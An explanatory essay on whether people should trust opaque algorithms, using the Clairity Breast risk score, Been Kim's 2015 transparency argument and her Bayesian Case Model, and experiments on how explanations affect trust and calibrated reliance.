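# Trusting algorithms that cannot be inspected: what transparency and reliability each contribute

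## What does it mean to trust an algorithm that cannot be inspected?

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input, such as an X-ray image or a loan application, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. Doctors, judges, scientists and ordinary citizens now act on the outputs of many algorithms whose workings they do not know. In some cases nobody knows the workings in detail, because the procedure comes from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts many numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. Been Kim, a computer scientist, claimed in 2015 that such systems must be transparent to earn experts' trust. Shen (2022) quotes this and several similar claims in *Trust in AI*. Defenders of computational reliabilism think that an algorithm's reliability can justify belief in its output, even if nobody can see how it works. Writers on both sides use "trust"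 and "transparency" in several senses, which a medical case helps to clarify.

In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Allix5, a program sold as Clairity Breast. It uses a routine screening mammogram to estimate, as a percentage, a woman's probability of developing breast cancer or being diagnosed with it within five years. The Breast Cancer Research Foundation says in *A Breakthrough in Breast Cancer Prevention* that the program detects patterns that correlate with later cancer even when the mammogram looks normal to the human eye. A radiologist therefore cannot check the score just by looking at the image again. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has started giving patients these scores, according to *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

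Suppose a doctor receives a score of 4%, higher than she expected from the patient's age and family history, and must decide whether to order more imaging. The FDA's conditions help her somewhat by requiring the maker to test the program on patients like those it will be used on, show that predicted risks agree with observed ones, publish the results on the label and keep monitoring performance after release. These steps provide reliability evidence, which shows how often a system is right and doesn't depend on knowing how it works. The conditions don't require the maker to explain why a particular mammogram received its score.

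### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust requires the person to perceive a risk. If the doctor had already decided to order the imaging and looked at the score out of curiosity, the question of trusting it would not arise.

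A person relies on an algorithm when she follows or uses its output, even if she doesn't trust it. A doctor may privately doubt a score but follow it because hospital policy demands it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A trustworthy system does what people would trust it to do, even if nobody trusts it. People can also trust a machine or a person that is not trustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified, and knowing it would have changed their minds.

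### The "extra factor"

Many philosophers would not call the doctor's attitude to the program trust. Their reason goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trusting people, rather than merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. Customers who no longer trust others not to poison the food in a shop may still rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep it safe. They trust the shopkeeper only if they count on him not to want them harmed. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, but someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them. On this view, a risk score, like an alarm clock, can be relied on but cannot betray anyone.

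Later philosophers mostly agree that trust is reliance plus what Katherine Hawley calls an "extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the objections to the view that it is good will. Good will looks unnecessary, because people seem to trust strangers without presuming any. It also looks insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Hawley proposes commitment instead. "Risk-assessment" views drop the extra factor and hold that to trust someone is just to judge the risk of relying on them to be low. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance.

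*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) applies the distinction to machines. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its errors. But the system has no feelings, so it cannot bear her good will, and nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot break a commitment to her. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that talk of "trustworthy AI" draws attention away from the responsibility of those who build and use it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as something like social partners, but Ryan regards this as misplaced trust. Durán and Pozzi describe a proposal that trust in AI is really trust in its designers, and Shen likewise separates trusting a tool from trusting the person or company that uses it.

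This dispute matters little for the doctor with the 4% score. Ryan and his opponents can agree that she needs grounds to expect accurate scores, and they differ over what to call her attitude once she has them. The dispute matters more after a failure. A company or a hospital can owe a patient an apology and a remedy, but a program cannot, whichever word one prefers. The definition of trust given above does not require good will, so it applies to machines without settling the philosophical question.

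Durán and Pozzi consider a harder case, in which a neural network accurately identifies criminals from their facial features. They argue that a judge could not properly trust it, however reliable it was, because sentencing people based on the shape of their noses would violate due process. This is a good objection, but it concerns what courts may do to people, and it would still apply even if the software had good will. It suggests that people may demand more of a system than accuracy.

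### Trust to do a stated thing

Jacovi and colleagues treat all trust in AI as contractual, meaning that a person trusts a system to keep to a "contract", or some stated or implied behaviour. She trusts the system to keep to a contract if she believes that it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract might be accuracy, equal treatment of different groups or the protection of private data, and a system can be trustworthy on one of these but not another.

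The FDA's letter resembles such a contract. Allix5 predicts the future risk of breast cancer in women not known to have it, using images from specified mammography machines. The letter excludes using Allix5 to detect an existing cancer. A doctor could have good grounds to trust the program's risk estimates without having any to trust it to find a tumour.

Even when the contract is only for accuracy, a user needs some way to tell an algorithm's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, and the average score does not provide that. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its errors fall at random, it is useless. But if it is right more often about certain groups of loan applicants, and the user knows which, she can sensibly depend on it for those groups.

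Shen gives the account a mathematical form. A contract consists of the range of cases on which the person will use the system, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule *S* that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The system's score is then

P(*S* = 1 | *B*),

the probability that it succeeds on the contract given *B*, all the evidence available about its behaviour. Shen calls this a trustworthiness score, which is slightly misleading. Two doctors with different evidence would assign different probabilities to the same program, whereas for Jacovi and colleagues trustworthiness is the program's actual capability. The formula really describes how much trust the evidence supports. It also requires someone to write the contract down, and Shen concedes that this is difficult for ethical demands.

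### Opacity

Opacity is the condition of a system whose route from input to output a given person does not know. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three sources of it:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state keeps the algorithm to itself.
- **Lack of technical skill.** The code may be available, but most people cannot read it.
- **Complexity.** Machine learning at the scale that useful applications require produces procedures that even specialists cannot follow.

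An owner can end secrecy by disclosing the algorithm, and users who lack the skill to understand it can get training or have an expert act for them. Neither remedy helps much with complexity. Publishing a network's millions of numerical settings would barely help the doctor.

Burrell's scheme also shows that opacity depends on the person as well as the system. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) points out that doctors routinely order blood tests without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the results. The test is opaque to the doctor but much less so to the pathologist.

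The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already made this relation explicit in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent *X* at a time *t* when *X* does not know, at *t*, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to accept the result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to *X* when *X*'s nature makes it impossible for *X* to know them all. A human could overcome ordinary opacity through study, but not essential opacity.

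Under this definition, a system easily counts as opaque in the ordinary sense, since one unknown relevant element is enough. That is a reason to treat opacity as a matter of degree, as San Pedro does in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Much also depends on which elements count as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of its justification while another finds it too trivial to state, and that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it. So showing that a system is opaque, even essentially opaque, is not enough to show that anyone should distrust it.

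Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose steps are too many and too fast for people to follow. He later extended the idea to machine learning. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that machine learning systems are hard to understand partly because training produces internal representations that no human designed and that may match no human concept. Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic, because scientists keep control over other parts of the process. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw a slightly different line, between systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice and systems that nobody could understand even in principle. They count opacity due to size as opacity in practice, and judge that nearly all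 systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

### Transparency, interpretable models and explanations

A system is transparent to a person to the extent that information about how it works is available to her, whether or not she understands it. Durán and Pozzi report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides this information into knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole, of how programmers have written it in code, and of how it ran on a particular occasion. The FDA requires the software documentation for Allix5 to include a technical description of the algorithm, which makes the program more transparent to the agency but not necessarily to the doctor.

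An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. The usual example is a small decision tree, which reaches an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Jacovi and colleagues observe that simplicity is not always enough. A layperson could follow every branch of a tree for a specialised medical task and still not know whether its questions were sensible.

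A post-hoc explanation accounts for a system's output after the fact. It can come from the system itself or from a separate method. LIME, a well-known separate method, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case. If the system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME doesn't make the system any simpler, and its list may not match the computation that produced the prediction.

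### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong, so more trust is not always better. For a system whose outputs are either right or wrong, such as one that labels a tumour malignant or benign, each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the system is right and whether the user trusts it.

| | Person follows the output | Person does not follow it |
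|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse: the person loses a correct answer |
| **System wrong** | Overreliance: the person adopts an error | Appropriate rejection |

Calibration requires more than following a system about as often as it is right. If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor who always follows it is right 90 times. A doctor who follows it in 90 cases picked at random, and chooses the opposite label in the other 10, can expect to be right in only 82, the 81 where she follows a correct output and the one where she rejects a wrong output. To be right more than 90 times, she needs some sign of which outputs are wrong.

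Risk scores complicate the table, because a patient can develop cancer after a score of 4% without the score being wrong. Statisticians call a set of scores calibrated when about four in every hundred women who score 4% go on to develop the disease, and likewise for other percentages. The FDA requires evidence of calibration. But calibration is a property of the program, and a doctor can still trust a well-calibrated program too much or too little.

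### Two questions

What makes people trust an opaque system may not be what justifies their trust. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user trusts a system because its interface looks polished. Her trust may well turn out fine, since developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models. But she would trust the system just as much if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted because the system's trustworthiness does not cause it.

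Justification also depends on evidence, and good evidence can mislead. A doctor who has read a sound trial of Allix5 has good reason to trust it, even if it later performs badly at her hospital because the patients there differ from those in the trial. Jacovi and colleagues recognise two grounds for such trust. She might find that the system's reasoning agrees with what she knows of good reasoning in her field, or she might have evidence of how it behaves, from tests or from use. The main dispute over what justifies trust is whether either ground is enough without the other. What causes people to trust a system is a question for experiments and field studies, and the answer need not involve either ground.

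## Why did Been Kim argue in 2015 that experts need transparency?

In her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, Kim (2015) starts with product recommendation. Online shops compute their recommendations without involving the customer, and typically nobody's life depends on the result. Kim thinks that systems need the knowledge of human experts in fields such as medicine and emergency response, where decisions can have serious consequences. She adds that such systems "must be transparent to earn experts' trust" and to become part of how experts work.

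Kim's claim is about what makes experts trust a system, and it leaves open whether their trust would be justified. The claim is strong because "must" implies that experts will not trust a system without transparency, not just that transparency makes trust more likely or is one of several ways to earn it. Kim uses "transparency" to mean that a system shows its internal states in a form that people who know nothing about machine learning can understand, which takes more than disclosure.

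### The argument, premise by premise

Kim does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In some fields, such as medicine and emergency response, bad decisions can have serious consequences. (Empirical, and hardly disputed.)
2. Good decisions in these fields need experts' knowledge as well as the patterns that a computer finds in data. (Empirical.)
3. So a system improves decisions in these fields only if experts adopt it and work with it. (Follows from 2, if experts remain in charge.)
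4. Experts adopt a system only if they trust it. (Empirical.)
5. Experts trust a system only if it is transparent to them. (Empirical.)
6. So a system improves decisions in these fields only if it is transparent to experts. (Follows from 3, 4 and 5.)

Premise 2 is about what computers cannot do alone, so it may be true in some fields but not others, or stop being true as systems improve. Premise 4 has exceptions, such as a doctor who follows a score she doubts because hospital policy requires it.

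The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which looks too strong as it stands, since doctors trust blood tests that are opaque to them. Kim could answer that the doctors trust the pathologists, who understand the tests. But then a system would only need to be transparent to someone, and its maker would not have to show the doctor anything.

In the thesis, Kim also argues for transparency on grounds that do not depend on trust. She wants experts to correct a system by adding what they know, which they can hardly do if its results make no sense to them.

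### The studies behind premise 5

Kim cites two papers for the link between transparency and trust. In *Trust building with explanation interfaces*, Pu and Chen (2006) tested ways of explaining recommendations to users. They found that an "organization-based" explanation, which arranges the recommendations in groups, was highly effective at building trust in the interface and made users more inclined to return to it. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied trust among test users of CALO, a software assistant that adapts to its user. They assumed that people would not use such assistants much unless they trusted them, which is close to premise 4.

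Kim cites a 2000 paper by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl and a later handbook chapter by Tintarev and Masthoff to support the link between transparency and acceptance. Both are about recommender systems. The 2000 paper deals with collaborative filtering, which recommends things to a person because people with similar tastes liked them.

Three of these four works concern recommendation, which Kim sets apart from medicine because so little is at stake. Although more is at stake in medicine, explanations could matter less to a doctor's trust than to a shopper's, because a doctor may also have clinical trials, a regulator's approval and the experience of colleagues to go on, while a shopper often has little besides the interface. Also, a study that finds more trust with one kind of explanation than with another cannot show that nobody would trust the system without any explanation.

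Kim's remaining support comes from case-based reasoning, a method that solves a new problem by finding similar problems solved before. She reports that Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) found users more confident in a solution when it came with an example case than when it came alone or with the rule that had produced it. This is awkward for premise 5, because the rule is more direct information about how the system worked. Users' confidence may depend more on how natural an explanation feels than on how much of the system it reveals.

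### Expert systems and the demand for explanations

The idea that experts would insist on explanations was decades old by 2015. It came from work on expert systems, programs that imitate the decisions of human experts, often using rules written with their help. Kim discusses TEIRESIAS, a program described in 1979 by Randall Davis, who later sat on her thesis committee. TEIRESIAS explained its results to an expert, who could then add or change rules. It used simple questions to locate a missing or faulty rule, and checked whether the new rule was consistent with what it already contained.

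Such a program could display the rules that explained its output. In Kim's view, its disadvantage was that it did not learn from large collections of data. Machine-learning programs do, but they often have no readable rules to display. Kim wanted to keep the two-way exchange between expert and program while letting the program learn from data.

The best early evidence of what experts wanted is a survey that Kim does not cite. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians about programs that would advise them on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians rated 15 demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated a program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42 on average, ahead of portability at 1.14. The demand that a program never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and the demand that it never make an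 error in planning treatment averaged −0.25.

Teach and Shortliffe's survey figures do not quite support their conclusion that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. Both statements about accuracy set perfection as the requirement, and a physician can reject that requirement while caring a great deal how often a program is right. Physicians also did not have to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself. Most of them had never used such programs, so what they said may differ from what they would do with one.

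The sample was unusual too. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, of whom 41% replied. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. Their demands had risen on average, from 0.44 to 0.72, and the order of importance had not changed.

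In their survey, Teach and Shortliffe advised designers to make programs justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". This recommendation does not clearly distinguish between earning trust and deserving it, because a persuasive justification would help a program gain acceptance just as well when its advice was wrong.

### The Bayesian Case Model

Kim responded to the loss of readable rules by explaining through examples. She cites research on skilled firefighters, who make decisions by matching a new situation to a typical case in which certain actions usually work. Her Bayesian Case Model sorts data into clusters, or groups of similar items, and describes each cluster with a typical example. She developed it with Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah, and the three also presented it in a separate paper, *The Bayesian Case Model* (2015).

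The model describes each cluster with a *prototype*, a real item from the data that best represents the cluster, and a *subspace*, the set of features that matter for belonging to it. When Kim ran the model on recipes, one cluster's prototype was a "generic chili recipe". Of that recipe's ten ingredients, the model marked beer, chili powder and tomato as the ones that mattered.

The mathematics describes how the items in a cluster could have arisen from its prototype. For each feature, the model gives every possible value a weight:

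- λ(1 + *c*) for the prototype's value, if the feature matters in this cluster
- λ for every other value, and for all values if the feature does not matter.

Here λ and *c* are positive numbers chosen in advance, and *c* controls how closely the cluster matches its prototype. These weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Before the model is given any data, the expected probability of a value is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

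Suppose the items are cartoon faces that can be red, blue or yellow, and the prototype is blue. Let λ = 1 and *c* = 50. If colour matters in the cluster, blue has a weight of 51 and the other two colours have a weight of 1 each, so the expected probability of blue is 51/53, or about 96%. If colour does not matter, all three weights are 1 and the expected probability of blue is 1/3.

These expectations then change with the data, because each face assigned to the cluster adds 1 to the weight of its colour. If six out of ten faces are blue, the expected probability of blue becomes 57/63, or about 90%, assuming colour matters. But if colour did matter, we would expect more of the ten faces to share the prototype's blue, so the data are also evidence against that assumption.

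The computer finds the clusters, prototypes and important features by Gibbs sampling, which starts from random guesses and repeatedly redraws each unknown given the current values of the others. Each feature of an item can come from a different cluster, so an item can combine parts of several prototypes.

The prototypes and important features are part of the model itself rather than a post-hoc explanation that might misdescribe it. But a user sees only the result of the sampling, not the 1,000 rounds that Kim used in her accuracy tests, so she can see what the clusters are but much less of how the model arrived at them.

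Kim compared the model's accuracy with that of latent Dirichlet allocation, a widely used method that describes each cluster by a list of probabilities. On handwritten digits the two were about equally accurate, at 77% and 76%. She concluded that making the model more interpretable had not reduced its accuracy. This comparison supports her conclusion, but she did not compare the model with the most accurate opaque classifiers, where a loss of accuracy would be more likely to show.

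In an interactive version, a user can change the result by choosing a different prototype or marking a feature as important. She also states whether she is "somewhat confident" or "very confident". If she is very confident, the program holds the feature fixed as she specified and rearranges the clusters around it. If she is only somewhat confident, it raises the prior probability that the feature matters, then uses the data to infer whether it does. If the data contradict her choice, the program reports the conflict and gives her the option to repeat the request with more confidence.

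### What the experiments measured

In the first test of the model, 24 people each sorted 16 recipes into groups, seeing only the ingredients. For half of the recipes, Kim described each group by the ingredients of its prototype, and for the other half by the ingredients that latent Dirichlet allocation ranked highest. The participants were right 85.9% of the time with the prototypes and 71.3% with the ranked ingredients, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. They took about the same time with both.

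This is good evidence that examples help people understand a grouping. Kim did not mark the important features in this test, so the improvement came from the prototypes alone. But when she asked participants which descriptions they preferred, she found no significant difference. With 24 people, she could easily have missed a modest preference. Still, they understood one kind of description clearly better without clearly liking it better, which is a reason to hesitate before inferring trust from understanding.

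The second experiment tested the interactive version, again on 24 people. They first said how they wanted to group a set of coloured and patterned shapes. The program then showed them a grouping that was as good as theirs by the program's own measure but did not necessarily match it. After editing this grouping, they agreed much more strongly that it matched what they wanted. This is useful in a tool but not surprising, since people who can change a grouping will usually bring it closer to what they want.

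The third experiment came closest to testing experts at work. Twelve people who had taught introductory programming explored 554 student solutions to homework problems and listed the different approaches students had taken. They used the interactive version for some problems and a version they could not edit for others, though a button in that version let them see a new grouping. Both versions displayed prototypes and highlighted the important words in the code, so the comparison tested the teachers' control over the groupings rather than transparency.

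The teachers preferred the interactive version and said it better helped them explore the full range of solutions. Kim prints 11 of the 15 survey questions, and none of them is about trust. The closest is about whether the teachers relied more on the interactive version to complete the task. For that question *p* was 0.085, so answers at least this lopsided would occur about 8.5% of the time if neither version had the advantage. Researchers usually require less than 5%. With only twelve teachers, this is weak evidence in either direction. One teacher reported having fewer insights with the version that could not be edited but being "more sure of them".

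Kim also studied emergency response. In that part of the thesis, 96 people planned responses to imagined emergencies. A different model inferred their final plans from a structured record of their conversations, with an average accuracy of 86%. She did not test whether emergency planners would trust the model.

The experiments measured understanding and satisfaction, and the participants mostly had little to lose. None of them had to decide whether to depend on a system when an error would matter. Premise 5 may still be true, but the thesis gives it almost no support beyond the earlier studies of recommendations and examples.

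### What kind of trust?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) names Kim among the researchers who treat interpretability as a prerequisite for trust, and asks, "But what is trust?" If trust is just the expectation that a model will do well, then showing that the model is accurate enough should settle the matter, and nobody would need to interpret it. Another possibility is that people trust a model when they feel at ease with it because they understand it, even if understanding it has no practical use.

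Lipton's argument about accuracy needs a small qualification, because an accurate model deserves a doctor's confidence only for the kinds of cases it has been tested on. Lipton allows for this by adding that trust might also mean confidence that a model will serve our real aims in the conditions where we use it, which may differ from the aims and conditions of its training. For example, people might trust a model that allocates police officers to make accurate crime predictions without trusting its allocations to be ethical or legal.

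Lipton shows why the difference matters with a medical example from earlier research. A model trained to predict the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would receive less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably object at once.

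That argument supports transparency as a way to find faults. It holds whether or not transparency makes doctors more trusting, and in this case transparency should have made them less trusting.

Lipton also warns that using transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with improving health care. If the transparent model is less accurate, patients get worse care so that doctors can feel comfortable. Even if premise 5 were true, it might be a reason to change doctors' attitudes rather than the models. Lipton adds that people are not transparent either. They give reasons for their decisions, but nobody can inspect the brain process behind a decision, and the reasons may not match it.

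In their survey, Teach and Shortliffe found that physicians wanted a program to behave as much like a human consultant as possible. A consultant can answer questions and defend a recommendation without being able to show the workings of her brain. The physicians were asking for explanations, which an opaque system might also be able to give.

### From high stakes to incomplete problems

Two years after the thesis, Kim gave a different account of when people need to understand a system. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, who had been a reader of the thesis, and Kim grant that not all machine learning systems need interpretability. They exempt systems whose errors have no significant consequences, and systems for problems that researchers have studied so well and validated so thoroughly in real use that people trust the decisions even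 though the system is imperfect.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that its users trust, even though an error could kill hundreds of people. By Kim's 2015 reasoning, such a system would have to be transparent to earn experts' trust. In the later argument, high stakes alone don't make transparency necessary, and a good record can take its place.

They argue that the need for transparency arises when people formulate a problem incompletely, leaving out something that matters, so that nobody measures the resulting error. A medical program might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to their treatment. It could score very well in tests of cholesterol control and still recommend treatments that fail in practice. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position,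 which engineers can measure and allow for.

Doshi-Velez and Kim find such gaps in several places. Designers of a complex system can almost never list all the ways it might fail. A notion such as fairness may be too abstract to write fully into a program, and two clear aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that people must settle case by case. Scientists who want knowledge rather than predictions cannot say in advance exactly what would count as having it. An explanation can reveal a gap, though Doshi-Velez and Kim call it only one way to do so. Their later article, *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, lists interpretable models as one approach among several, alongside openness about data and software and the inspection of a model's outputs.

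This is a better argument than the one in the thesis, because it gives a reason to want transparency even if experts are happy to trust a system without it. But it is in some tension with the exemption for validated systems. If designers can almost never list every way in which a complex system might fail, then aircraft collision avoidance presumably has gaps too. The exemption makes sense only if long use in real conditions can expose failures that nobody thought to list, and that depends on the conditions staying much the same.

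The statistician Roger Peng doubted that the line between the two sorts of system would last. In *When do we need interpretability?* (2017), he replied that a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong, when people need to know why and how to fix it. A film recommender can go very quickly from not needing an explanation to needing one. Peng is surely right about repairs, but they are a job for engineers, and a pilot can depend on a collision warning without being able to fix the system that issued it.

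### What survives of the 2015 claim

Experts can trust a system that is not transparent, and one of Kim's own papers gives an example, aircraft collision avoidance. Shen, too, later denied that interpretability is necessary for trust. It is still plausible that experts want explanations and will adopt a system more readily if it provides them. To test this, researchers would have to give experts real decisions and compare an explained system with an equally accurate one that offers no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves say that an evaluation should match the claim being made, and the recipe and homework studies do not match a claim about trust. Later experiments have tested the effect of explanations on trust directly.

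Kim's argument about correction is stronger. Experts who are supposed to add their own knowledge to a system's output need to understand that output, and the recipe study shows that prototypes can help them do so. But the argument does not apply to every system that experts use. A radiologist cannot usefully edit a risk score from Allix5, the mammogram program, the way a teacher can rearrange a set of homework solutions.

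The argument from incompleteness also holds, but it applies to parts of a decision rather than to whole fields such as medicine. Whether a woman develops breast cancer within five years is a well-defined outcome, so Allix5's maker can test the risk estimates without explaining them. Whether a score of 4% justifies more imaging also depends on the patient's wishes and the harm a false alarm would do her. The doctor knows that the score leaves these out and can allow for them without seeing inside the program. Transparency is more useful when nobody has noticed what a program leaves out, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

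## What do explanations do to people's trust in experiments?

Since 2015, researchers have run many experiments that compare people who see a system's explanations with people who use the same system without them. Participants are often paid online volunteers and sometimes clinicians. Some experiments measure how much people trust the system, usually by asking them. Others measure calibration, meaning whether people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Explanations tend to raise trust slightly, but they improve calibration much less reliably, and in some experiments they made people more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

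### How much people trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, leaving out generative AI, and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

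The studies behind the average also found very different results. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation between the studies to real differences rather than chance. The correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, based on their estimate of the spread.

There are reasons not to rely on the exact figure. The pool mixes different kinds of studies, including 17 on data governance and ethics and 18 on interface design. Most measured trust by questionnaire, and if users rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it, those who already like the system may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis also write that they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 studies that measured trust through interviews and observation, and they don't explain how these produced correlations. Elsewhere in the paper,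 they report the main result as 0.194, with a different test statistic. The relationship is probably positive and small, but the paper can't support a much more precise estimate.

Sometimes other things matter more to people than an explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which participants used a tool to calculate their carbon footprint. The participants appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but it hardly affected their experience of the tool or their plans to use it. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

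The effect of an explanation may also depend on whether people like the result. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied an online course in which students graded one another's essays and an algorithm then corrected for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to three levels of transparency. One group saw the final grade and a note that it came from their peers. A second group also read a short description of the correction. A third read the description and saw the original grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them. All the students then rated the grading, and Kizilcec combined their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

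| Average trust score | Grade only | With the procedure | With the procedure and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Among students with disappointing grades, the description of the procedure raised trust, but the additional figures undid the gain. Across all students, transparency had no detectable effect. Kizilcec suggests that disappointed people look harder for a justification, which a fair-sounding procedure provides, while the original grades may confuse them or draw their attention back to the result.

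The experiment was small, with 30 to 39 students in each group before the split by expectation. The trust score also includes students' ratings of how well they understood the grading, so a clear explanation could raise the score without making anyone more willing to depend on the system.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found that trust rose more steadily in a simulation of loan approvals. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of the important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed account and 4.22 with an explanation that participants could question. But only 15 people took part and each saw one kind of explanation, so each average comes from about four people. Everyone used both a good system, about 90% accurate, and a bad one, about 65% accurate. Sunny reports that people accepted the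 bad system more readily if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be concerning, because people would be trusting a system more even though it was no more accurate.

### Why more trust can look like better judgement

In Kizilcec's experiment, the same algorithm produced all the grades, so the differences in trust between the three groups cannot reflect differences in its trustworthiness. To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to measure it separately for cases a system gets right and cases it gets wrong.

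Take a yes-or-no question, and let

- *p* be the share of cases the system gets right
- *r* be the share of its right answers that people follow
- *w* be the share of its wrong answers that people follow.

People are then correct in a share of cases equal to

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose a system is right 84% of the time, and people follow 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They will be correct in 82% of cases. If an explanation leads them to follow 95% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to about 85%. But they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates is still 30 percentage points. Greater compliance alone improves accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time, and the improvement is larger the more accurate the system is.

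*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this could explain why many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. The AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its suggestions.

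A stricter test considers what people would have decided without the advice. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) describe reliance as appropriate when someone who is initially wrong follows correct advice, or someone who is initially right ignores incorrect advice. Researchers can check this directly only if they record each person's answer before showing the advice, and in many experiments they don't.

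### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that are unusually good tests of transparency, because they changed what people could see of a model and kept its predictions the same. The 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment. The simpler version used two features, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw the model's formula, with either two or eight features, while others saw only its predictions.

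The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The others guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, so they evidently understood it. But their own estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than the participants on those.

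Participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not use it any differently. This is a reason to be careful with questionnaires. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

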